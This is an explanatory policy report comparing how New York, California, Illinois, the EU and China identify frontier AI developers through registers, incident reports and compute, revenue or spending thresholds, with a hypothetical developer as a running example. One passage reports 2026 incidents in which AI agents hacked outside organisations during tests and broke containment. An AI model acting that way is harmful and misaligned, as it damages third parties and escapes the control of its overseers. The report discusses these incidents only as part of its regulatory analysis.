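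A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send DIGIT regular summaries of any of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The National Law Review reports that the department wants these within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless it has agreed to another schedule.

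California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and defines catastrophic risk the same way. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. The law firm Jones Walker contrasts this with New York's choice of a financial regulator known for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement.

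| Filing | Who files | Where it goes | How soon | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement (New York) | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | Before developing, deploying or operating in the state; renewal at least every two years | Anyone can see the names of those who have filed; DIGIT sees the rest |
| Incident report (New York) | All frontier developers | DIGIT | 72 hours | DIGIT and the government bodies it chooses |
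| Incident report (California) | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | That office and some other government bodies |
| Summary of risks from internal use (New York) | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | Quarterly, or on a schedule DIGIT accepts | Authorised staff and the government bodies DIGIT chooses |
| Summary of risks from internal use (California) | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Quarterly, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Officials |
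| Safety framework (both states) | Large frontier developers | The developer's website | Reviewed at least once a year | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report (both states) | All frontier developers | The developer's website | By the time a new model is deployed | Anyone, apart from redactions |

California may learn the names of many large developers without a register, because a company that sends officials its first summary of internal risks shows that it exists and considers itself covered. A register still has two advantages. New York collects owners and contacts in a standard form before anything has gone wrong, and it must publish the names. In California, outsiders have to assemble a list of large developers from company websites, and a company with no published safety framework might be breaking the law or might not be covered by it. A company's absence from New York's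 list is ambiguous in the same way, but much easier to notice.

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that an unregistered company has passed 10^26 operations. California has a better way of hearing from insiders than New York, because SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers and the amended RAISE Act contains no such protection. New York's Attorney General does run a whistleblower portal, and in September 2026 her office invited technology workers to use it to report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development.

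Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements are similar to California's, but it also requires independent audits of safety compliance from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer's staff follow its published framework, which officials cannot learn from a register or a website. The audits will reveal little about developers unknown to officials, since a company that conceals its training runs is unlikely to hire an auditor.

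### Sharing reports between states

A developer that sells access to its model nationwide will usually have duties in all three states, so officials in one may hold information that another lacks. New York's law allows DIGIT to send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to "other governmental entities" and requires it to consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. The law does not define governmental entities or limit them to New York's, so DIGIT could apparently send a report to California's Office of Emergency Services or to officials in Illinois. When deciding, DIGIT may consider how severe the incident was, whether the danger continues and whether agencies need to coordinate.

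If Calder had an incident on 1 March and recognised it at once, New York would receive a report by 4 March, but California might not receive one until 16 March. A call from DIGIT could give California twelve more days to respond. DIGIT might even call about a developer too small to be on New York's register.

The provision on sharing does not mention disclosure statements. The names will be public, so another state would mostly need a contact. New York seems to have expected this, because the first contact on each statement is responsible for answering inquiries about the RAISE Act from DIGIT "or other governmental entities". That duty would be of little use if DIGIT could not tell those entities who the contact is.

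New York exempts the reports DIGIT passes on from its own freedom of information law, but once a report leaves the state, another state's law could make it public. Before sending anything sensitive, DIGIT would be wise to get a written agreement and check that the receiving agency has its own exemption. DIGIT may consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, but does not have to.

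California may share information less freely with New York than New York does with California. SB 53 allows California's officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". That phrase could include DIGIT, but it more naturally means California agencies. Officials must also give strong weight to the risks to trade secrets and security before they share, which is more cautious than New York's wording.

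If the federal government adopts a reporting duty at least as strict as New York's, DIGIT may let developers comply with that instead, provided they send DIGIT copies of their reports at the same time. A federal law could also displace the state's rules, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have done for incident reporting. In a December 2025 executive order, the Trump administration announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court if they conflict with its policy of minimal regulation.

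While the state laws remain in force, comparing the two states' records would be an easy way to check whether New York's register is complete. Both states use the same thresholds, so a company that reports to California as a large frontier developer should also be on New York's register if any of its frontier models are in use there. DIGIT could start with the safety frameworks that large developers publish on their websites under California law, without asking California for confidential information, and contact any developer missing from its register. This check would still miss a developer that had ignored both states' laws, and a company that neglects one is more likely than most to neglect the other.

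## How do the European Union and China identify AI developers?

The European Union requires developers to notify it of their most powerful models, and it can classify a model itself if the developer does not notify it. China sets no threshold based on computing. Its internet regulator requires companies to file certain AI services, and in practice a new public chatbot cannot launch until its filing is complete. The EU can therefore learn about a model while the developer is still planning it, whereas China normally learns about it when the developer wants to offer it to users.

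### The EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act covers any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). The Act calls such a company a provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

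Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, the legal test behind the presumption is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", judged by benchmarks and other technical methods. The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its capabilities, but a company can estimate that amount before there is a model to test.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in New York and California, and the EU adds no revenue test. A start-up with no revenue that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model for sale in Europe would have to notify the Commission, but neither state would count it as a frontier developer. Calder's fifty thousand chips would pass the European threshold in just over two days, compared with about 23 days for the American one. The Commission is reviewing the threshold and can change it without new legislation.

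### When a provider must notify the Commission

According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the test or after "it becomes known that it will be met". One of the Act's recitals explains the second date on the grounds that large training runs take planning, so a company that reserves computing in advance can know the total before training ends. Once Calder has settled on a run of 3 × 10^26 operations for a model it will sell in Europe, it should notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training is months away. In New York it would not become a frontier developer until training began.

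Calder would send its notice to an email address at the AI Office, with the information needed to show that the model qualifies.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model complicates this because it leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). Read literally, that would exempt Calder's model until its first sale and leave the early deadline with little purpose. The European Commission takes a stricter view, writing in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that providers must notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". That reading works for a company that intends to sell its model, but a company that trains one purely for its own research has a good argument that it owes no notice.

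Other internal use is less clearly exempt. Another recital suggests that a provider's own use is exempt only if it is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. Calder would probably be covered if its staff used the model to answer customers of its older products, but probably not if they used it only to design the next model.

Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

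A provider may contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk even though it meets the test. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model keeps its classification. Because the provider submits its arguments with the notification, the Commission learns of the model even if it accepts them.

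### What the Commission can do about a silent provider

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported to it, it may designate the model as such on its own initiative. It can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, based on criteria that include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users and the model's level of autonomy, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of this part of the Act. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

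The Commission can act on its own initiative or on a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can also request information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert has to give reasons, describe the facts and name a point of contact for the provider. These requirements are easier to meet for a model already in use than for a rumour about an unknown laboratory.

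The duties for providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But it did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year, and until then the Commission depended largely on what developers chose to tell it.

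Outsiders can now help identify developers too. In July 2026 the Commission announced a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Only the whistleblower tool is likely to reveal a model that has no customers. The AI Office has limited staff to follow up such leads. Shortly before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 people worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

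Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before they place a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy and answers the AI Office's questions. It must resign if it believes the provider is breaking its duties under the Act, and tell the AI Office why. It therefore does more than the agent who receives legal papers for an American corporation. However, a provider that ignores the Act will not appoint a representative. Providers of free and open-source models need one only if the model poses systemic risk.

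Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. By early December 2026, the Commission appeared not to have published the list or named the companies that had notified it. It says that most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and that the AI Office has been receiving information from providers since 2025. Officials may have fairly complete information, but nobody outside can check it. New York has to publish the names of its filers, so its register, though much shorter, may become more useful to outsiders.

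### The first requests for information

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with no turnover can therefore still be fined.

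The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as a representative for providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but under the Act a model provider that fails to comply with a request risks a fine. Mätzler adds that the AI Office now expects providers to have worked out whether the rules cover them and to have appointed a representative.

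Some of the requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. This second group is the best evidence so far that the EU can find companies that have not come forward, because officials compiled the list without the companies' help. But a missing summary is easy to notice once a model is on sale, and many of these companies may be well below 10^25 operations, so the list shows little about whether the Commission could find an unannounced training run.

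The most contested requests concern incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed in November that officials had asked both companies about every case in which a model broke containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

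Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the research exemption puts such tests outside the Act. If they are right, the clause that exempts some unreleased models from notification also exempts them from the safety duties during testing, which is when the 2026 incidents happened. The Commission knew whom to ask about those incidents because OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in Europe. A laboratory with nothing on the market might have had the same accident without receiving a letter from the Commission.

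In an open letter, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Such checks would help most with known developers that understate a training run to stay below 10^25.

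### China's filings

China began by registering recommendation algorithms. Since March 2022, companies have had to file these with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase is broad enough to cover most services through which the public receives or shares information. A company has ten working days after launching a service to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the area of use and a self-assessment. If the filing is complete, the regulator issues a number within 30 working days, which the company must display. The first public list, in August 2022, contained 30 algorithms from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

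China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, extended the duty to file algorithms to services that generate text, images or speech, and to companies that supply the technology to such services. A developer may therefore have to file an algorithm even if it sells only to other businesses.

Generative AI services need a second, more demanding filing. It grew out of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. The measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any generative service with the same influence on public opinion. The company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which examines the application before the national office decides. A new chatbot will usually need both filings.

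The company tests its model before it applies. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 set out how:

- The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
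- It keeps at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those drawn from this bank.
- It keeps at least 500 more that the model ought to answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those drawn. Without this test, a model could pass the others by refusing everything sensitive.

A national standard replaced the document in November 2025. The tests mainly cover what a chatbot will say to the public. They reveal much less about the dangers that American and European rules on frontier models focus on, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control.

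A company whose app connects to a model someone else has already filed, and uses it directly, only has to register with the provincial office. It must also tell users which filed model the app uses and give its filing number. The registrations show officials which products depend on which models. Neither New York nor the EU requires anyone to report this information.

China's Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed generative AI services and 105 registered ones at the end of 2024. By 1 November 2025 there were 611 filed and 306 registered. These are counts of services, and one company may have several. Few of the companies could have trained a frontier model, since the rules apply to a small firm's chatbot as well as to the largest laboratory's. An official looking for frontier developers would have to pick a handful out of hundreds of entries.

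### Why a filing can work like a licence

In practice, the generative AI filing works much like a licence to launch, although the Chinese word for these filings, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, which is not formally a permission. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, more than five months later, when the first group of companies had cleared the new procedure.

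Unlike New York's office, Chinese officials can withhold the filing, and the service cannot legally open until they grant it. They can send an application back for more tests or take longer to review it, and the company loses customers while it waits.

Developers need this permission to offer a service to the public, but not to train a model. The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If Calder were Chinese, it could train its model and use it internally for six months without filing under these measures, and would have to apply only when it prepared to sell access to the public. A Chinese company that served only customers abroad could also be exempt.

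### Unfiled services and the app stores

The fines for not filing are small. The 2022 rules cap the fine for an unfiled algorithm at 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), and allow it only if the company refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious. Officials can also order a company to suspend an unfiled service, which is the more important penalty because the company loses access to the public.

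In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included products that offered generative AI to the public without a filing or registration. In June it reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, AI agents and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat). The regulator did not say how many were unfiled and how many had broken other rules, for instance by producing fake nude images. The total is several times the number of filed and registered services at the time, so many products had reached users before officials acted. Many were probably small tools built quickly on another company's model rather than the work of frontier developers unknown to the regulator.

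App stores do part of the checking. The deep synthesis rules require them to verify that a service has completed its security assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove it if it has not. About two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese store, telling developers that such services needed permits. Officials did not have to track down each developer, because the developers depended on Apple to reach their users.

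App stores can check only the apps that companies submit. A company can instead reach users through a website, though officials can order a Chinese host to take the site down and can have a foreign site blocked.

### Silence and secrecy

If a developer sells a powerful chatbot to the public without filing anything, the European Commission can designate the model and enforce the stricter duties, though the model may stay on sale in the meantime. Chinese officials can have the service taken down without first determining how powerful the model is or how many operations went into training it. China's method requires less technical judgement and gives companies a much stronger reason to file, because filing brings the right to sell, whereas a European provider that notifies the Commission mainly takes on extra duties. But China's method also makes companies wait before they can sell, including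 hundreds whose services pose no catastrophic risk.

If Calder plans to sell its model in Europe, then under the Commission's reading of the Act, EU officials would receive a notice months before the training run. Under China's filing rules, officials would not be informed until the company prepared to launch. The EU's advantage depends on Calder being honest about its plans. A company could describe a run as research, decide later to sell the model, and notify officials only then. Officials would find it hard to prove that the company had intended to sell the model all along.

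If Calder never meant to release the model, it could probably stay out of both systems. The Commission could designate the model, but only after officials learned of it and showed that the Act covers it. The Chinese state may hear of a large laboratory in other ways, such as through approvals for data centres or public investment, but its AI filings were not designed to find one.

The EU can also overlook an unusual kind of model that is on the market. In its guidelines, the Commission expects a general-purpose model to generate language, which leaves the status of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, unclear. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 anyway, or revise the guidelines, which are not binding. President Biden's 2023 order covered such models through a separate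 biological threshold. Until the Commission does something similar, the developer of a powerful biological model can reasonably conclude that it has nothing to notify.

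## Which developers fall outside the legal thresholds?

The developer of a protein model may fall outside the European rules because of what its model produces. Many more fall outside the law because they used too little computing power or earned too little revenue. The thresholds in New York and Europe exclude different companies, some of which could build very capable models.

### Why laws count operations and revenue

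Laws base their thresholds on the amount of computing used in training mainly because a company can estimate it before there is a model to test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate it.

One method uses the model's design. For a common type of large language model, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, which are the fragments of words in the training data. If Calder plans a model with a trillion weights and 50 trillion tokens, training would take roughly 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^26, operations. The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. At 40 per cent of peak speed, Calder's fifty thousand chips would take about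 174 days to perform that many operations. An official with both calculations can check one against the other.

The guidelines accept estimates that are off by up to 30 per cent. A company that honestly estimates its training run at 9 × 10^24 operations, and therefore sends no notice, might have used almost 1.2 × 10^25 and passed the European limit.

Revenue is even easier to measure, because accountants already calculate it. It is a fair guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, but regulators can't learn anything about the model from it.

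The amount of computing used to train a model is a better guide to danger than the developer's revenue, though still a poor one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment, that no research had shown models above 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The figure appeared in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Most of the bill's supporters defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

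### Six cases in New York and Europe

Suppose the developers below all do some work in New York and, except in the last case, offer their models in the EU.

| Developer | Training and revenue | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder | 3 × 10^26 operations; $2 billion | Large frontier developer; must register | Must notify the Commission |
| Orrin, a start-up | 2 × 10^26 operations; no revenue | Frontier developer; need not register | Must notify |
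| Tessel, a software company | 8 × 10^25 operations; $600 million | Not a frontier developer | Must notify |
| Lantern, a group of volunteers | Adds 10^22 operations to an open model that took 1.5 × 10^26; no revenue | Probably not a frontier developer | Not the provider of the modified model |
| Pike, a small company | Trains a small model on the outputs of Calder's, using 2 × 10^24 operations; $20 million | Not a frontier developer | Provider of a general-purpose model; need not notify |
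| Calder, keeping its model internal | 3 × 10^26 operations; $2 billion from other products | Must register if it develops or runs the model in the state | Probably need not notify if the use is purely internal |

Orrin's training run was twice New York's compute threshold, so Orrin is a frontier developer. But it earned nothing last year, so it is not a large frontier developer and doesn't have to file the disclosure statement under section 1428. Orrin must still report critical safety incidents. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties for an unreported incident only from large frontier developers, so Orrin faces no fine under the Act if it fails to report one.

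A change of owner could put Orrin on the register. The revenue test also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner. If a supermarket chain with $5 billion in revenue bought control of Orrin, Orrin would become a large frontier developer, although its model would be no more dangerous. Orrin's status would not change if an investor put in the same money without gaining control.

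Tessel has enough revenue to count as large but has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. New York counts any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that a developer adds later, so another 2.1 × 10^25 operations on Tessel's model would put the company on the register.

The answer could also depend on which operations Tessel counts. If a developer uses a model to generate private training examples, the European Commission counts the operations used to generate all of them, including any the developer discarded. New York's text does not mention such examples. If Tessel used 3 × 10^25 operations to generate them, its total would be 1.1 × 10^26 by the European method and perhaps still 8 × 10^25 in New York.

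When Calder keeps its model internal, it stays on New York's register only because it has revenue from other sales. A laboratory that trained the same model for its own use and was funded entirely by investors would have no revenue, so, like Orrin, it would not have to register. The revenue test therefore exempts well-funded laboratories that sell nothing, as well as poor start-ups.

New York's Act exempts some developers regardless of size. It does not apply to the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, or to Empire AI, a research consortium in the state. It does not exempt universities outside New York.

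### Distilled models

New York's legislature originally tried to deal with distillation, the method that Pike uses. The first text of the law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model in two ways:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million
- a model distilled from one of those, at a computing cost above $5 million.

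The first text already contained the 10^26 figure, so Mondaq's statement that the amendment introduced the computing threshold is only partly right. The amendment removed both cost tests and the distillation provision, and added the revenue test.

Pike would probably have fallen outside the first text as well. The cost covered only the final training run, at average market prices for rented computing. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, Pike's 2 × 10^24 operations cost about $2.8 million. If Pike had spent $6 million, its model would have counted as a frontier model, but Pike would still have had no duties, because they applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The clause on distillation mainly affected companies like Calder, which would have had to write safety protocols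 for their small models as well as their large ones.

The clause also covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and only smaller models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. A company could have argued that its model was slightly worse than Calder's, or that the model had learned from rewards instead of examples.

The first text was stricter towards Orrin than the amended one. At the same prices, Orrin's run would have cost about $278 million, enough to make Orrin a large developer whatever its revenue. But a cost test weakens as chips get cheaper. A run of just over 10^26 operations costs about $139 million at $2 an hour but only $97 million at $1.40, and at the lower price the resulting model would not have legally counted as a frontier model.

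Under the first text, a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took on the seller's duties. The amended text has no such rule, and its definition of a frontier developer covers only those who train models, so a buyer that had never trained one would apparently not have to register.

In Europe, Pike has to count the operations it used to generate private examples with Calder's model, but not the 3 × 10^26 that Calder used to train that model. Pike's total is therefore far below 10^25, and it would not have to notify the Commission unless its model matched the most advanced ones. The Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative. If Calder had made the small model, the guidelines would probably treat it as part of the large one, because they count a provider's work after the main training run as part of the same model's life cycle. Two equally capable small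 models could therefore have different legal status because different companies made them.

### Modified models

Lantern's volunteers start from open weights that already took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. Lacking a company does not exempt them in New York, where a "person" includes any group of people acting in concert. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model, and on the natural reading Lantern counts only its own 10^22, which cost about $14,000 at the prices above. A more aggressive reading would add the original training run, since the definition of a frontier model includes it, and would make thousands of hobbyists frontier developers.

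The European Commission treats someone who modifies another developer's model as the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification took more than a third as many operations as the original training. To meet that test, Lantern would have to use more than 5 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $69 million.

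If Lantern did cross that threshold, it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk, because the original model had systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission and manage the risks, but it could limit its documentation to its own changes.

Sometimes only the original company knows how many operations the training took. If Lantern can neither find out nor estimate the number, its threshold becomes a third of the relevant legal limit. The rules are therefore stricter for modifiers when the original developer doesn't disclose the number. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of what Lantern could otherwise have used.

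The European Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same new data takes more computing. It conceded in 2025 that few modifications might currently meet the test. Its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit, since most people who adapt a model will have no new duties.

A threshold of one third of the original computing can miss dangerous changes. A short round of extra training that uses far less computing than that can undo the training that made a model refuse harmful requests. Small changes can also add up. If four groups in turn each added a quarter of the original computing, the model would have had twice its original training, yet each group could argue that it had stayed below a third.

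### How a fixed limit ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing, so a threshold that covers models with a dangerous ability today may not cover them later. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations to reach some level of ability, and algorithms become either 3 or 6 times more efficient every year.

| Time | Operations needed at 3 times a year | Operations needed at 6 times a year |
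|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the slower rate, a developer could reach that level after two years with a ninth of the computing in New York's definition, which is still just above the European limit. The computing needed would fall below the European limit about a month later. At the faster rate, it would fall below that limit after about fifteen months.

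Both rates are illustrations, and the real one is uncertain because it varies by task and new methods arrive unevenly. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, claimed a far larger gain in October 2024. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, he said that letting a model reason before it answers was like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. His figure is a comparison, not a yearly rate, and he works for the company selling the method. But it shows a gap in both laws, which count the computing that went into a model but not the computing that customers or staff later use to run it.

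As chips get cheaper and training budgets grow, more developers pass any fixed threshold. Officials can end up with too many developers on the register while the ones they most need to know about fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would shorten the register but leave out more of the capable models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

Which error is worse depends on the danger. If the main worry is that new abilities will surprise everyone, regulators should cover the most advanced models and can stop covering older ones. If the main worry is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, regulators should also cover cheaper models that acquire it, because the ability is no less dangerous in them. EU law is closer to the first view. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects the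 standard to change over time. A model that qualifies in 2026 might therefore lose its classification later without becoming any safer.

The Act gives New York's office no express power to change the limit of 10^26 operations, but the office must recommend any updates to the law in a yearly report, starting in January 2028. The European Commission can change its own limit, and an internal note listed a review as a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which would be needed to identify dangerous models that use little computing.

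### How many models are above each limit

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 operations to train, and 22 more that might have. It estimated that only two had taken more than 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The Opus 4 estimate was speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model might have been below New York's limit.

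Twelve developers, including Google, OpenAI and the Saudi oil company Aramco, made the 33 models, so a register of companies would be shorter than these lists of models. Only xAI and Anthropic had a model that appeared to exceed 10^26 operations. Aramco was in a similar position to Tessel, with enormous revenue and a model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 operations. These counts are more than a year old, and the totals are certainly higher now.

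The estimates are rough because few developers publish how much computing they used. When a company revealed too little, Epoch AI often estimated the amount from the model's scores on standard tests. Epoch checked this method on models whose computing it knew and found it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, made this way, was 6.4 × 10^25 operations, but an average error could mean the true figure was 1.4 × 10^26, above New York's limit.

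Forecasts are even less certain. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that 235 notable models would exceed New York's limit of 10^26 operations by 2030, with a range from 61 in its cautious scenario, where investment levels off, to 528 in its aggressive one. In the middle scenario, only about 11 notable models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the computing used by the largest training run, so most models above New York's limit would be well behind the frontier by then.

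At least 324 models had reached the lowest European threshold, 10^23 operations, by May 2025, though some may not have met the rest of the definition of a general-purpose model. Epoch AI considered only 156 of them notable, so its forecasts leave out many smaller models that the European rules could cover.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base legal duties on how much a company spends on AI research rather than on how much computing goes into a model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an example. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after writing the paper.

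Their case against computing thresholds begins with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It was better than earlier models at mathematics and programming because OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that was better at programming than many frontier models. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini and its successors were below even the European threshold.

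New York and the EU have partly answered this criticism by counting reinforcement learning towards the total. They have not dealt with small models that perform well because they use more computation when answering, or with systems that combine dozens of small models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that any computing limit raises, such as whether to count computing used for synthetic data or failed experiments, and whether to count repeated work twice when a run crashes and restarts. Eleven days after their paper appeared, the European Commission answered some of these in its guidelines. Computing used to make private synthetic data counts, but a failed experiment whose results the company discards does not. Research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans" does not count either. It is unclear how this applies when an AI system does the research and learns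 from it.

A limit based on spending avoids most of these questions. A company would report periodically on all the systems it trains, stores or runs, so no official would have to decide whether a variant was a new model. The rules could also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as careless hiring or the theft of a valuable algorithm. Lawmakers without technical training could follow changes in company budgets, and small firms would have no paperwork.

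The greatest advantage of a spending test for a register is that it does not depend on sales. Calder would have to file whether it sold its model or kept it internal. A laboratory with no revenue that spent $2 billion of its investors' money would also have to file, in the year it planned to spend the money and perhaps before it trained anything. The FRONTIER Act has a spending test for registration too, but it loses this advantage because it also requires $50 million in revenue.

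A company might split its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. This is convincing for famous companies, but less so for a laboratory officials have never heard of, whose accounts may be private.

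Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about another objection, that a spending threshold would miss small firms with dangerous models. If models well behind the frontier become able to help make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders will not cover the people who build those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest that a separate rule might work while only a few firms have such models, and that governments should make critical infrastructure harder to attack. They still think large developers would need special rules, because new dangers are likely to appear in those developers' systems first.

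Whether Orrin would have to register depends on what share of its research budget went to its final training run, which cost about $278 million. If the share was a tenth, roughly what final runs made up of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, Orrin spent $2.8 billion and would have to register. If it was a third, Orrin spent about $830 million and would not. The regulator would therefore miss the more efficient laboratory, which can do the same work for less.

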